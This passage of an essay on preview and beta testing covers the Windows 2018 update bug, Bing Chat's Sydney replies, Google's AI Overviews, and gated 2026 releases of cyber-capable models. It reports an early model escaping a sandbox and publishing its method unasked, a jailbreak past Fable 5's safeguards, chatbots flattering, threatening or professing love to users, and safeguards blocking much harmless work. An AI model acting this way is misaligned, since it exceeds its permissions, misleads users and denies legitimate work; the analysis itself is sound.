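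By the calculation in the previous section, a fault that affects one user in 10,000 has a 95% chance of reaching at least one person in a group of 30,000. The Insiders did encounter the fault, and they described its symptom correctly. There are two published explanations of why Microsoft missed the reports.

Fortune (2018), citing the technology site Engadget, reported that nobody flagged the problem because it seemed to affect only a few users. Insiders file reports in the Feedback Hub app, where other Insiders can endorse them. The number of endorsements is a good measure of how common a fault is, but not of how severe it is. Among a million testers, a misplaced icon that bothers one in ten could collect 100,000 endorsements, while a fault that destroys the files of one in 10,000 could collect at most about 100.

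Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped past Microsoft* instead attributes the failure to catch the bug to Microsoft confusing the reports with those of another bug that had the same symptoms. The Insiders did not know that moved folders were the cause, so they could report only that their files had vanished, and Microsoft could not tell the two bugs apart from their reports.

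Both explanations may be right, since a company is more likely to misread a report if few people have made it. Microsoft responded by adding a field to the Feedback Hub where users could state a problem's impact and severity, so that it could spot serious faults "even when feedback volume is low". This addresses the first explanation but would do less about the second, because people who have lost their files will describe the loss as severe whichever bug caused it. To identify the bug, Microsoft needed an engineer to ask a few of the affected users how they had set up their folders.

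### Problems nobody met and reports nobody noticed

These cases show two ways an early release can fail to reveal a fault. Testers may never encounter it, as with the software that crashed only in market A. Or they may report it without the developer recognising the problem, as happened when Microsoft missed reports of deleted files.

After a bad launch, a developer needs to know which of these happened, because the usual response, recruiting more testers, helps mainly with problems that testers never encountered. It would have helped Microsoft only a little in 2018. More Insiders would have lost files and reported it, but if staff believed they already knew the cause, they would have filed the new reports with the old ones. The formula in the previous section treats every report as a separate chance of discovering the fault, but a single mistake by the person who sorts the reports can cause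 all of them to be missed.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is a related case. The company's expert testers felt that something was wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to favourable ratings.

A count of reports can't show which kind of failure has occurred. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) explains why and proposes a way to decide whether software is ready to launch. It uses the statistician I. J. Good's method of estimating how much remains undiscovered from the number of things seen exactly once. If a beta automatically records 1,000 encounters with faults, and 40 of the faults turn up only once, the method estimates that about 4% of further encounters will be with faults nobody has met yet.

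The method needs a record of every time someone encounters a bug, which public bug lists don't provide. Filing a report takes effort, so most bugs get one report no matter how many people encounter them, and a bug that has affected thousands looks the same as one that has affected a single person. The paper therefore recommends using automatic records from beta versions, such as crash data, for this calculation.

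### Which lessons apply to language models

Testers differ from the public in ways that affect how often a product fails, and correcting for those differences has had limited success. Both findings almost certainly apply to language models. If Microsoft's later forecast was still wrong by about 44% after careful work on failures that a computer can count, an AI developer should expect to do no better when it forecasts how often a model will give bad medical advice. The developer should also look at each language and country separately, because a company in a hurry is likely to look at a worldwide average, which will not reveal a fault that appears in only one language.

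Skilled, heavy users ran into more crashes than ordinary people, so the Windows betas probably overstated how often most people would see one. AI previews may err in the opposite direction, because the same kind of user may be better than most at spotting a chatbot's false answers and less likely to act on them. A preview could then record many mistakes and still understate the harm those mistakes will do.

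The lesson of October 2018 applies even more strongly to chatbots, because serious harms from them are rare and a report of one may look like an odd message from a confused person, as the first emails about ChatGPT did to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025. Asking users how serious a problem is would take little effort and would help in some cases. But users have to know that something has gone wrong, and people whom a chatbot has misled or flattered often don't, unlike people who have lost their photographs.

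This is also why many of the tools that make beta testing work for Windows and Firefox have no equivalent for a model's replies. Windows detects when a program crashes and, if the user agrees, sends a report without waiting for a complaint. A wrong reply causes no crash that could trigger a report. Firefox's developers can group reports of the same fault by signature, an identifier taken from the crash itself. A model may express the same error in many different ways, so staff or another model must decide which replies belong together. The mistake that Microsoft made with two similar bugs is therefore easier to make with a chatbot.

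Repairing a language model also differs from repairing ordinary software. Microsoft found the code that deleted the folders and released a corrected version to testers a week after launch. Flattery in a language model does not come from any single part of its weights, and retraining the model to stop it may change other behaviour. However, a company can withdraw a faulty model quickly. OpenAI returned everyone to an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas Microsoft could not remotely restore the files its update had deleted.

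Some failures of AI models that act on a user's computer can be counted automatically, much as Windows counts crashes. If an assistant such as Claude for Chrome deletes an email that it should have kept, for example, the deletion leaves a record. Developers could therefore use telemetry to find many of these failures during a preview, provided the record also shows whether the user wanted the email deleted.

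## What the early users of Bing Chat and Google's AI search found and missed

In 2023 Microsoft and Google both built language models into their search engines and first offered the new versions to people who had signed up. A strange or mistaken reply doesn't trigger a crash report, so the companies relied heavily on people to notice and complain. Journalists and people amusing themselves made many of the complaints, and both companies suggested that the faults mostly appeared when people used the products in unusual ways.

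### Bing Chat's first ten days

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing, which put a chatbot beside the search results. Anyone could try a few sample queries and join a waiting list, and Microsoft said it would expand the preview to millions of people within weeks (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public. Bing searched the web for each request and gave the model the top results, a method called grounding.

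Microsoft had tested the chatbot for months. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of its safety work, Microsoft staff and OpenAI began in late summer 2022 by trying to get harmful replies out of a version of GPT-4 that had no safeguards. A team of experts then attacked the search product in several rounds, and other testers looked for weaknesses without trying to break it.

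Strange conversations appeared within days. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing insisted to testers that the year was 2022 and told them to change their attitude when they corrected it. In the best-known case, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour chat on the evening of 14 February in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide, and urged it to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. About an hour in, it wrote that its real name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, and that it loved him. It later told him that he was unhappily married. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

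At about the same time, Microsoft published its view of the first week in *The new Bing & Edge*. It reported that it had testers in more than 169 countries and that 71% of ratings on the AI answers were a thumbs-up. It also acknowledged that conversations of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies in a tone Microsoft had not intended. The likely reasons it gave were that a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought most people would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting. It also hadn't fully envisaged people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

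On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. It said in the announcement, another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, that most people found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Testers soon asked for longer conversations back. On 21 February, in *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60 and blamed the trouble on "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not typically find.

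Microsoft kept raising the limits as it grew more confident. Digital Trends (2023) reported an increase to 10 turns a conversation and 120 a day on 8 March. By September the limit was 30 turns a conversation, and OnMSFT (2023) quoted Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, as saying that nobody reached it. Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot.

### Whether a laboratory test could have found it

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Jordi Ribas, who ran Microsoft's search engineering, made a milder claim in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*: his team had learned more from two weeks of real users than from several months in the laboratory. His claim is easier to believe, since users also revealed weaknesses with live sports scores and figures from financial reports. In response, Microsoft planned to give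 the model four times as much search material for factual questions.

Scott's claim doesn't fit Microsoft's numbers. If 1% of conversations reach 50 messages, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Fifty messages is about 25 turns, well beyond the 15 questions at which Microsoft noticed trouble. If only one in 20 of these long conversations went badly wrong, Microsoft would have needed about 6,000 conversations for the same chance of seeing one, and a company of its size could easily have collected that many from employees. The 1% comes from people keen enough to join a waiting list, who may chat for longer than most, but even if the share were ten times smaller, Microsoft would have needed only 60,000.

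The more likely explanation is that nobody inside Microsoft had long conversations with the chatbot. Testers who think of a product as a search engine will ask it a question, check the answer and move on. Telling them to keep talking would have been enough to find the fault. Microsoft could also have automated the work, though its experts would first have had to see long conversations as a risk. By April 2023 it was using a program that played the part of a user, followed conversation templates written by those experts, and could continue for as many turns as they chose.

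### The complaints from India

Some earlier users had already encountered the fault. Microsoft had been testing Sydney in India since late 2020, using older models. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint on Microsoft's support forum. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you."

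The customer service representative who answered the post did not understand it and asked whether it concerned Bing, which was close to the truth. Another user wrote that Microsoft should either fix the chatbot completely or remove it. Three months later, after the preview had gone wrong, Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without a single complaint of this kind. He later conceded that a few reports seemed to have slipped past his team (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

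Mollman could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were genuine, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many people took part in the trial or exactly which model Gupta was using. But Gupta's post predates the publicity by almost three months, so he could not have copied Roose's experience. The replies that Willison (2023) quoted from the thread, in which the chatbot called itself perfect and beyond feedback, closely resemble those testers received in February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. The forum has since closed, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

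Users had reported the fault, but Microsoft had not recognised it, as with the Windows update of 2018. More testers in India would have helped only if someone who understood the chatbot had been reading the forum.

Matsakis thinks Microsoft's executives can be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts but should not have been surprised by Bing Chat's behaviour. In 2016 the company had released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrawn it in less than 24 hours, after users provoked it into posting racist and sexist messages. She also criticises Microsoft for not revealing the Indian trial at first. If it had disclosed the trial in February, journalists and researchers could have looked for complaints before the preview grew.

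### Whether the Bing preview worked

The preview did limit how many people encountered the problem. Microsoft partly fixed the fault ten days after launch by limiting the length of conversations, while it still controlled who could join. It kept the waiting list until 4 May, when Microsoft (2023) opened the preview to anyone with a Microsoft account and reported more than half a billion chats in 90 days. If Microsoft had released the chatbot to all Bing users on the first day, far more people would have had long conversations with it before the limit.

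Microsoft had announced Bing Chat at a press event and let journalists in, so it learned in public, with its reputation at stake, that the chatbot's tone could change in long conversations. It cut conversations short, which kept the model from reaching that point but did not fix the underlying fault. In April it was still evaluating other solutions. Microsoft did not publish a count of the people the chatbot had insulted or upset. The preview's main achievement was getting Microsoft to act on a fault that its earlier trial had already exposed.

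### A year of volunteers, then glue on pizza

Google moved more slowly. In May 2023 it began testing the Search Generative Experience, which put AI-written answers above its search results, in Search Labs, a programme that people join to try unfinished features. In May 2024 it renamed the answers AI Overviews and began showing them to everyone in the United States, whether or not they had opted in.

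Within about two weeks of launch, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One advised using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another treated the question "How many rocks should I eat?" as serious. Google explained the errors at the end of the month in *AI Overviews*. Before launch, it had asked expert testers to attack the feature, evaluated it on samples of typical queries, and tried it on some real search traffic. Google wrote that none of this was quite like having millions of people use the feature for many new kinds of search, including nonsensical ones that seemed designed to produce mistakes.

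Google attributed the rocks answer to what it calls a data void, a subject on which little good material exists. Hardly anyone had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and few websites discussed it seriously. A geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website, and the system found that page and summarised it faithfully. Google blamed the glue answer on sarcastic posts in discussion forums.

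Google blamed both answers mainly on uncommon queries. That explanation fits the rocks answer much better than the glue answer, because any cook might sincerely ask why cheese slides off a pizza. The glue answer was wrong because the system used a bad source and failed to recognise a joke. Google's account therefore made the fault sound rarer than it was.

Google also said that many screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking in pregnancy and depression. Google has an interest in saying so, but it also has the search records to check. A developer that relies on the public to find faults will receive fake reports along with real ones, and outsiders often can't tell them apart, as Mollman could not with Gupta's post.

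Google claimed that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that it already displayed above some results, but it published no accuracy rate for either. It also reported that answers broke its content rules, which cover harmful and obscene material, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure doesn't measure how often answers were wrong, and Google did not say whether it had counted the glue and rocks answers as violations.

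Even at a rate of one violation in 7 million queries, a group of volunteers might report very few. By the formula for rare faults, they would need to make about 21 million queries for a 95% chance of meeting one violation. If they reported only one in 100 of the violations they met, they would need about 2.1 billion queries for the same chance that Google would hear of any.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, showed less satire and humour, limited its use of forum posts where they might mislead, and stopped showing AI Overviews for some queries where they had not helped. It also tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions. On 12 June, about two weeks after Google described these changes, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reported that the glue advice was still appearing. Google bombing was an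 old prank in which people coordinated links to push a chosen page up the search results.

### Why the volunteers hadn't shown it

In its account of its tests before launch, Google does not mention the year in Search Labs, so readers can't tell whether the volunteers never saw such answers or reported them and Google thought them unimportant. Both probably happened to some extent.

The volunteers mostly searched for ordinary reasons. If an odd question comes up once in a billion searches, a test covering 100 million searches has only about a 10% chance of including it. Once a screenshot of the answer spreads, thousands of people may type the question in an afternoon to see whether the answer is real, and then invent similar questions.

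This also explains why testing the feature on a share of real traffic did not help enough. Such a test can include people who never volunteered, but they were searching before publicity about the feature changed what people typed. Even a perfectly random sample taken before a launch can't include searches that people make because of the launch.

Volunteers also judge mistakes differently. People who switch on an experiment expect it to go wrong and have little reason to publicize its mistakes. After May 2024, the same answers appeared by default at the top of the search engine most people use, with Google's authority behind them, so people had more reason to post the silly ones.

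### AI Mode

Google took a similar but quicker route with AI Mode, a version of its search engine that answers every suitable question in a conversation. It developed AI Mode with help from people it called "AI power users", according to *A closer look inside AI Mode* (Marini, 2025). After trying it on staff and trusted testers, Google opened it in Search Labs in March 2025, starting with people who paid for its AI subscription. AI Overviews had more than a billion users by then. *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* explained that Google wanted feedback from the people "most eager to try it out".

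These testers were well suited to improving the product, but they were a poor guide to how the public would use it. Enthusiasts ask the long, detailed questions that Google built AI Mode to answer. Marini quotes a Google researcher as saying that the company had spent 25 years teaching people to type as little as possible when they search. Most people who came to AI Mode from ordinary search would have that habit, and a model has to guess more about what someone wants when the question is three words long.

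Google's *AI in Search* announced on 20 May 2025 that AI Mode would open to everyone in the United States, about 11 weeks after the trial began. The expansion was somewhat gradual. Engadget's *Google is rolling out AI Mode to everyone in the US* (2025) reported that some regular Search users had received it in the preceding weeks, giving Google a chance to observe people who had not joined Search Labs.

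The Labs volunteers started with a customised version of Gemini 2.0 and used it for most of the trial. In launch week, Google moved both AI Mode and AI Overviews in the United States to a customised version of Gemini 2.5. The newer model was probably better on average, but the Labs group would have had little time to find any fault specific to it.

Google warned at the start of the trial that AI Mode might seem to take on a persona or express an opinion, and said it would show ordinary web results when it lacked confidence in an answer. It gave no error rate then or at the general release. It did report that people were happier with their results, and that in large markets such as the United States and India, AI Overviews had raised use of Google by more than 10% for the kinds of query that show them. That increase doesn't show that the answers were accurate, since people may search again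 when the first answer is unhelpful.

Everyday accuracy is much easier to measure than the rate of rare, absurd answers. If 5% of AI answers were wrong, people checking a random sample of 1,000 would probably get an estimate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Google could do this even in a short trial if it drew the sample from the public's searches and had someone check the facts instead of asking users whether they were pleased.

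### What the length of a trial didn't buy

| Trial | Early users | Time before wider release | Fault | Who brought it to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Users in India and other markets | About two years | Hostile replies | Forum users, whose reports Microsoft missed |
| Bing Chat preview | People on a waiting list, and journalists | 12 weeks | Hostile or infatuated replies | Journalists and other testers, within ten days |
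| AI Overviews | Search Labs volunteers, then a share of ordinary searches | One year | Absurd answers drawn from jokes and satire | The public, after launch |
| AI Mode | Power users, trusted testers and subscribers | 11 weeks | Answers that might seem to have a persona or opinion | Google, which gave warning of it in advance |

Within days, Bing Chat's preview exposed problems that Microsoft had failed to learn about from two years of testing in India, and a year of use by volunteers did not prevent Google's embarrassing launch. Longer trials matter for harms that develop slowly, but the hostile replies and the glue answer could each appear in a single session. Catching faults like these depended more on whether someone had a reason to use the product in an unexpected way, and whether their report reached a person who could act on it.

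AI Mode's calmer launch doesn't show that Google's shorter trial was better designed, because Google had already spent a year repairing AI Overviews in public and could apply the same filters for satire and nonsense to the new product. Foolish AI answers were also less of a novelty by then, so people had less reason to share them.

### Whether journalists find faults that nobody else would

Roose conceded that he had pushed Bing out of its comfort zone and that most people would use it for homework and shopping. Ordinary users would have been even less likely to come across the fault in the rocks answer. Hardly anyone asks how many rocks to eat, and a person who does is unlikely to follow the advice.

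The other cases don't support the claim nearly as well. The testers who argued with Bing about the year were correcting an obvious mistake, which anyone might do. As far as the post shows, the most provocative thing Gupta did was compare the chatbot with a robot. Columnists weren't the only people who had long conversations, either. If Microsoft had set no limit and 1% of its first half a billion chats had run to 50 messages, there would have been 5 million chats of that length, though this depends on what the company counted as a chat.

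Talking to a chatbot for company looked eccentric in February 2023, and Microsoft was surprised that people used its search engine that way. By the time of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update two years later, it had become common among ChatGPT users. Roose had used Bing much as many lonely people would later use chatbots, except that he did it deliberately and knew what he was talking to. A lonely person may not see a chatbot's declaration of love as a fault.

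Journalists and hobbyists tend to find faults sooner than other users and report them more effectively, because they recognise an odd reply as a malfunction, save the conversation and have an audience. Gupta and Roose both described a hostile or unstable chatbot called Sydney. Microsoft's forum staff did not understand Gupta's complaint. The New York Times put Roose's account on its front page, and Microsoft set its limits on the chatbot a day later.

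Reporters' attention is uneven because they look for replies that will surprise readers. In April 2023 Microsoft warned that Bing's chatbot was more likely to state things its sources did not support when people asked for calculations, company earnings, exact dates or prices. A slightly wrong price won't make the news, and the person who asked for it may never find out.

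## Previews limited to chosen partners because of risk

A gated preview admits only partners the developer has approved. The developer may still want feedback, but its main aim is to limit misuse or to give people who defend computer systems a head start over attackers. This kind of preview excludes users like the journalists who got hostile replies from Bing's chatbot, which they could do because Microsoft had given them access and they used it in ways its own testers had not.

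Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released some models only to chosen partners, for much the same reason. Their models had become good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them.

### Why let defenders go first

A model that finds security flaws can help a program's maintainers repair them or help criminals break in. If everyone gets the model on the same day, criminals have the easier job because they may need only one unrepaired flaw, while maintainers have to find and repair all of them and wait for users to install the repairs. Differential access means giving defenders a new ability earlier than everyone else, or in a stronger form, to correct this imbalance.

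A longer head start helps more. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a widely used program, and the maintainers can repair 50 a week. They will have repaired about 93 after a head start of 13 days and 450 after nine weeks. In both cases most of the flaws are still open when attackers get the model, although the maintainers can repair the worst ones first.

Repairs also protect only the people who install them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first of these models, describes a test on version 147 of the Firefox browser that used faults Mozilla had already fixed in version 148. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned such faults into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so success in it is not the same as breaking into a real browser, but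 it suggests that delaying updates becomes more dangerous once such a model is widely available.

The head start that a restricted preview gives defenders ends when attackers can get a comparable model from any developer. On 26 June 2026, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) claimed that OpenAI's new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a security test, while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI also restricted its model at first, but the next company to match Mythos Preview might not.

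### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it offered the model to organisations that look after important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. A developer that runs such a preview has to decide whom to admit, what they may do, how to monitor them, what to charge and when to widen access.

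Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that much of the internet runs on. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later extended the programme to about 150 more in over 15 countries.

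The terms limited partners to using the model for cybersecurity. JPMorganChase, for instance, could use it to look for flaws in the bank's software but not to write investment research.

Anthropic monitored the partners with classifiers that sorted suspicious requests into three kinds. The first was work that is almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm. The second was work with some honest uses but a high potential for harm, such as developing an exploit (a working method of attack). The third was work that defenders routinely do, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic did not block any of these for its partners, since defenders need to do much of what attackers do, but it kept its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. In models for general release, it planned to block the first kind, and the second in many or most cases.

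Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, around four or five times what OpenAI would charge for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The price probably deterred few partners, because Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if spread evenly over the first 50 or so organisations. It gave another $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

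Anthropic did not set a date or a test score for widening access. It wrote that it was learning about the model while it built the next generation of models for general use, along with their safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required the restriction and so did not set conditions for lifting it.

The evidence for the restriction was strong, though most of it came from Anthropic. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, which outside testers estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. However, that network had weak defences, and the model failed on another simulation, of an industrial control system.

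Anthropic also had reason to be careful about the model going beyond its instructions. During a test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic believed the final version was much better behaved, but still urged its partners not to use it where a reckless action could do lasting harm.

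### A system card for a model few people could use

Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. From the card, companies that expected attackers to have similar tools could learn what those tools could do, and rival developers could see which tests were no longer informative because the model did too well on them.

The card also has a new "Impressions" section on users' experiences with the model. Most of these users were Anthropic staff. They found that Mythos Preview disagreed with them more readily than earlier models did and could work alone for hours on a programming task. They also found that it wrote densely, as though the reader already knew what it was referring to, and tended to end conversations too soon. Some engineers who worked alongside it step by step thought it was too slow to be worth using.

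Anthropic compiled this picture partly by giving the model access to staff discussions about it and asking it to describe its own habits. The company warned that the model tends to tell neater stories than the facts support, and that the section was illustrative and should not count for or against the formal tests. Even so, the section has the kind of detail that made OpenAI's "vibe checks" useful in 2025, and Anthropic published it, whereas OpenAI did not disclose its testers' doubts until after the launch.

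### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a single new model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, with fewer safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, Anthropic described Fable as similar in ability to Mythos Preview.

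Anthropic built Fable 5's defences on the plan it had set out in April. Classifiers checked each conversation and stopped the model from replying when a request looked dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The company says this safety margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. In the month before the release, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

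Mythos Preview clearly influenced this design, because Anthropic learned from it what an unprotected model of that strength could do. The influence of the Glasswing partners is harder to trace. In its June accounts, Anthropic credits the testing of Fable's safeguards to the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testing firms and its own staff, who together spent thousands of hours attacking them. The partners had been using a model whose cybersecurity filters monitored use without blocking it. They could produce many examples of honest security work that the classifiers would flag, which are valuable for training. But because they were never blocked, they could not tell Anthropic how easily someone might get round a block or how annoying the blocks would be. Within three days of Fable's launch, Anthropic reported that many users had complained that its safeguards were too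 broad.

### What the US government required in June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

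The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so most of what the public knows about its wording comes from the company that objected to it. But a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), that the Commerce Department sent the letter, and Fortune (2026) reported that the department used its national security export controls.

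The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several flaws in some software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the code, even its small Haiku 4.5. By this account, the researchers had bypassed the safeguards to reach abilities that other models already offered. Anthropic had the most to gain from this comparison, but anyone with access to the report could repeat it.

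The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of approved US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision to lift them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work.

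Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to reporting serious jailbreaks quickly. It presented these commitments as a continuation of its existing work. They were not entirely voluntary because, according to Cyber Security News (2026), the letter that lifted the controls cited such commitments as the basis for doing so and reserved the right to bring back the licensing rules if Anthropic failed to keep them.

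### GPT-5.6 Sol: a preview at the government's request

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 in three sizes, the largest called Sol. It first showed the government its plans and what the models could do. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the 26 June release to a small group of partners, who could use the models through the API and Codex, its programming tool, but not in ChatGPT. NDTV Profit reported that the government had approved all 20 partners, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation.

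In the same post, OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the norm but accepted the delay as the quickest way to a broad release. Meanwhile, it worked with the administration on a repeatable process under a recent executive order on AI and security. OpenAI's own rules did not require it to restrict access. It judged that Sol fell short of "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, because the model found flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers' code but could not by itself build a complete attack from them.

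OpenAI left its safeguards on during this preview to learn how often partners could still get their normal tasks done, a purpose Glasswing had not had. While Sol was writing an answer, a classifier could pause it so that a larger model could review the conversation, and repeated suspicious requests could lead OpenAI to review the whole account. OpenAI expected these checks to stop some legitimate work. Separately, it had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips attacking the safeguards, and outside experts were to continue the attacks during the preview.

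The partners started with a preview system card, and OpenAI promised more test results for the broad release. It made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, after 13 days. That is long enough to discover that a filter keeps interrupting ordinary programming, but much too short to fix a large share of the flaws the model could find.

### Gated releases in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and planned to add ChatGPT's paying users and API customers within days. It had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI therefore restricts Astra mostly within the product, by having the public version refuse advanced requests about cyberattacks.

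OpenAI offers fuller abilities through a programme called Daybreak, which has one tier for defenders, Daybreak Blue, and another for people authorised to attack systems for their work, Daybreak Red. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws, to selected Red customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI would extend access to all approved Red customers over the following weeks, and that by default requests must come from networks OpenAI has approved. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using it.

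Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave it first to selected cybersecurity specialists. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* says Google planned to add others from its Fairwind Program, which has 650 partners. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* reported that Google was using the limited release to evaluate its safeguards and gather feedback. Google opened Carbon more widely 13 days later, on 10 November. NewsBricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) calls this a public release, but it went to subscribers to AI Ultra, which starts at $100 a month, and to paying developers and businesses.

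| Model | First access in 2026 | First users | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | None; Fable 5, with safeguards, followed on 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 partners | 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | A limited set of organisations | Planned within days, for paying users |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | Selected cybersecurity specialists | 10 November, for top-tier subscribers and paying businesses |
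| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Approved Red customers only |

Some of these are not really previews any more. A preview is supposed to end in general availability, but Mythos has become a product that permanently requires verification. Anthropic has kept issuing its strongest models in two forms, and according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Security teams and biologists can apply for the less restricted form through verification programmes, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

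### Who chooses, and who loses

Critics of gated previews object first to governments picking a company's customers. The June order against Anthropic shows how badly such choices can match the danger. Nationality is a poor predictor of whether someone will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to distinguish its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while the company's own foreign engineers could not. The order also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted defenders. Some of them lost a tool for protecting their systems because of a weakness in a different version of the model. US organisations regained access first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it for other partners in the US and abroad.

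Companies have a strong commercial interest in believing that their safeguards are good enough, so an outsider with the power to block a release is a useful check on them. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On the evidence available, the June order failed that test, because the letter did not explain the danger and the public still can't read it. But this is an argument for a better process, and OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6 was also mainly about making an improvised process permanent. Google's approach to Carbon was milder. It worked with US authorities on a voluntary process for testing the model before its wider release, according to NewsBricks' *Gemini 4 Carbon Launched With Advanced AI Cybersecurity*.

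A second complaint is that restricted previews give insiders an advantage. Most of the best-known Glasswing partners are among the richest companies in the world. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a smaller competitor outside the programme had to use weaker models for at least nine weeks. The developers answer that the partners maintain software everybody uses, so everybody benefits when they fix it. That is convincing for Linux or a web browser, but much less so for a commercial security product that benefits only its buyers. Restricting the model to cybersecurity also limited the advantage, because partners could not use it to get ahead in the rest of their business. Subsidies widen access somewhat. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to pay for access by government agencies and essential services with little money.

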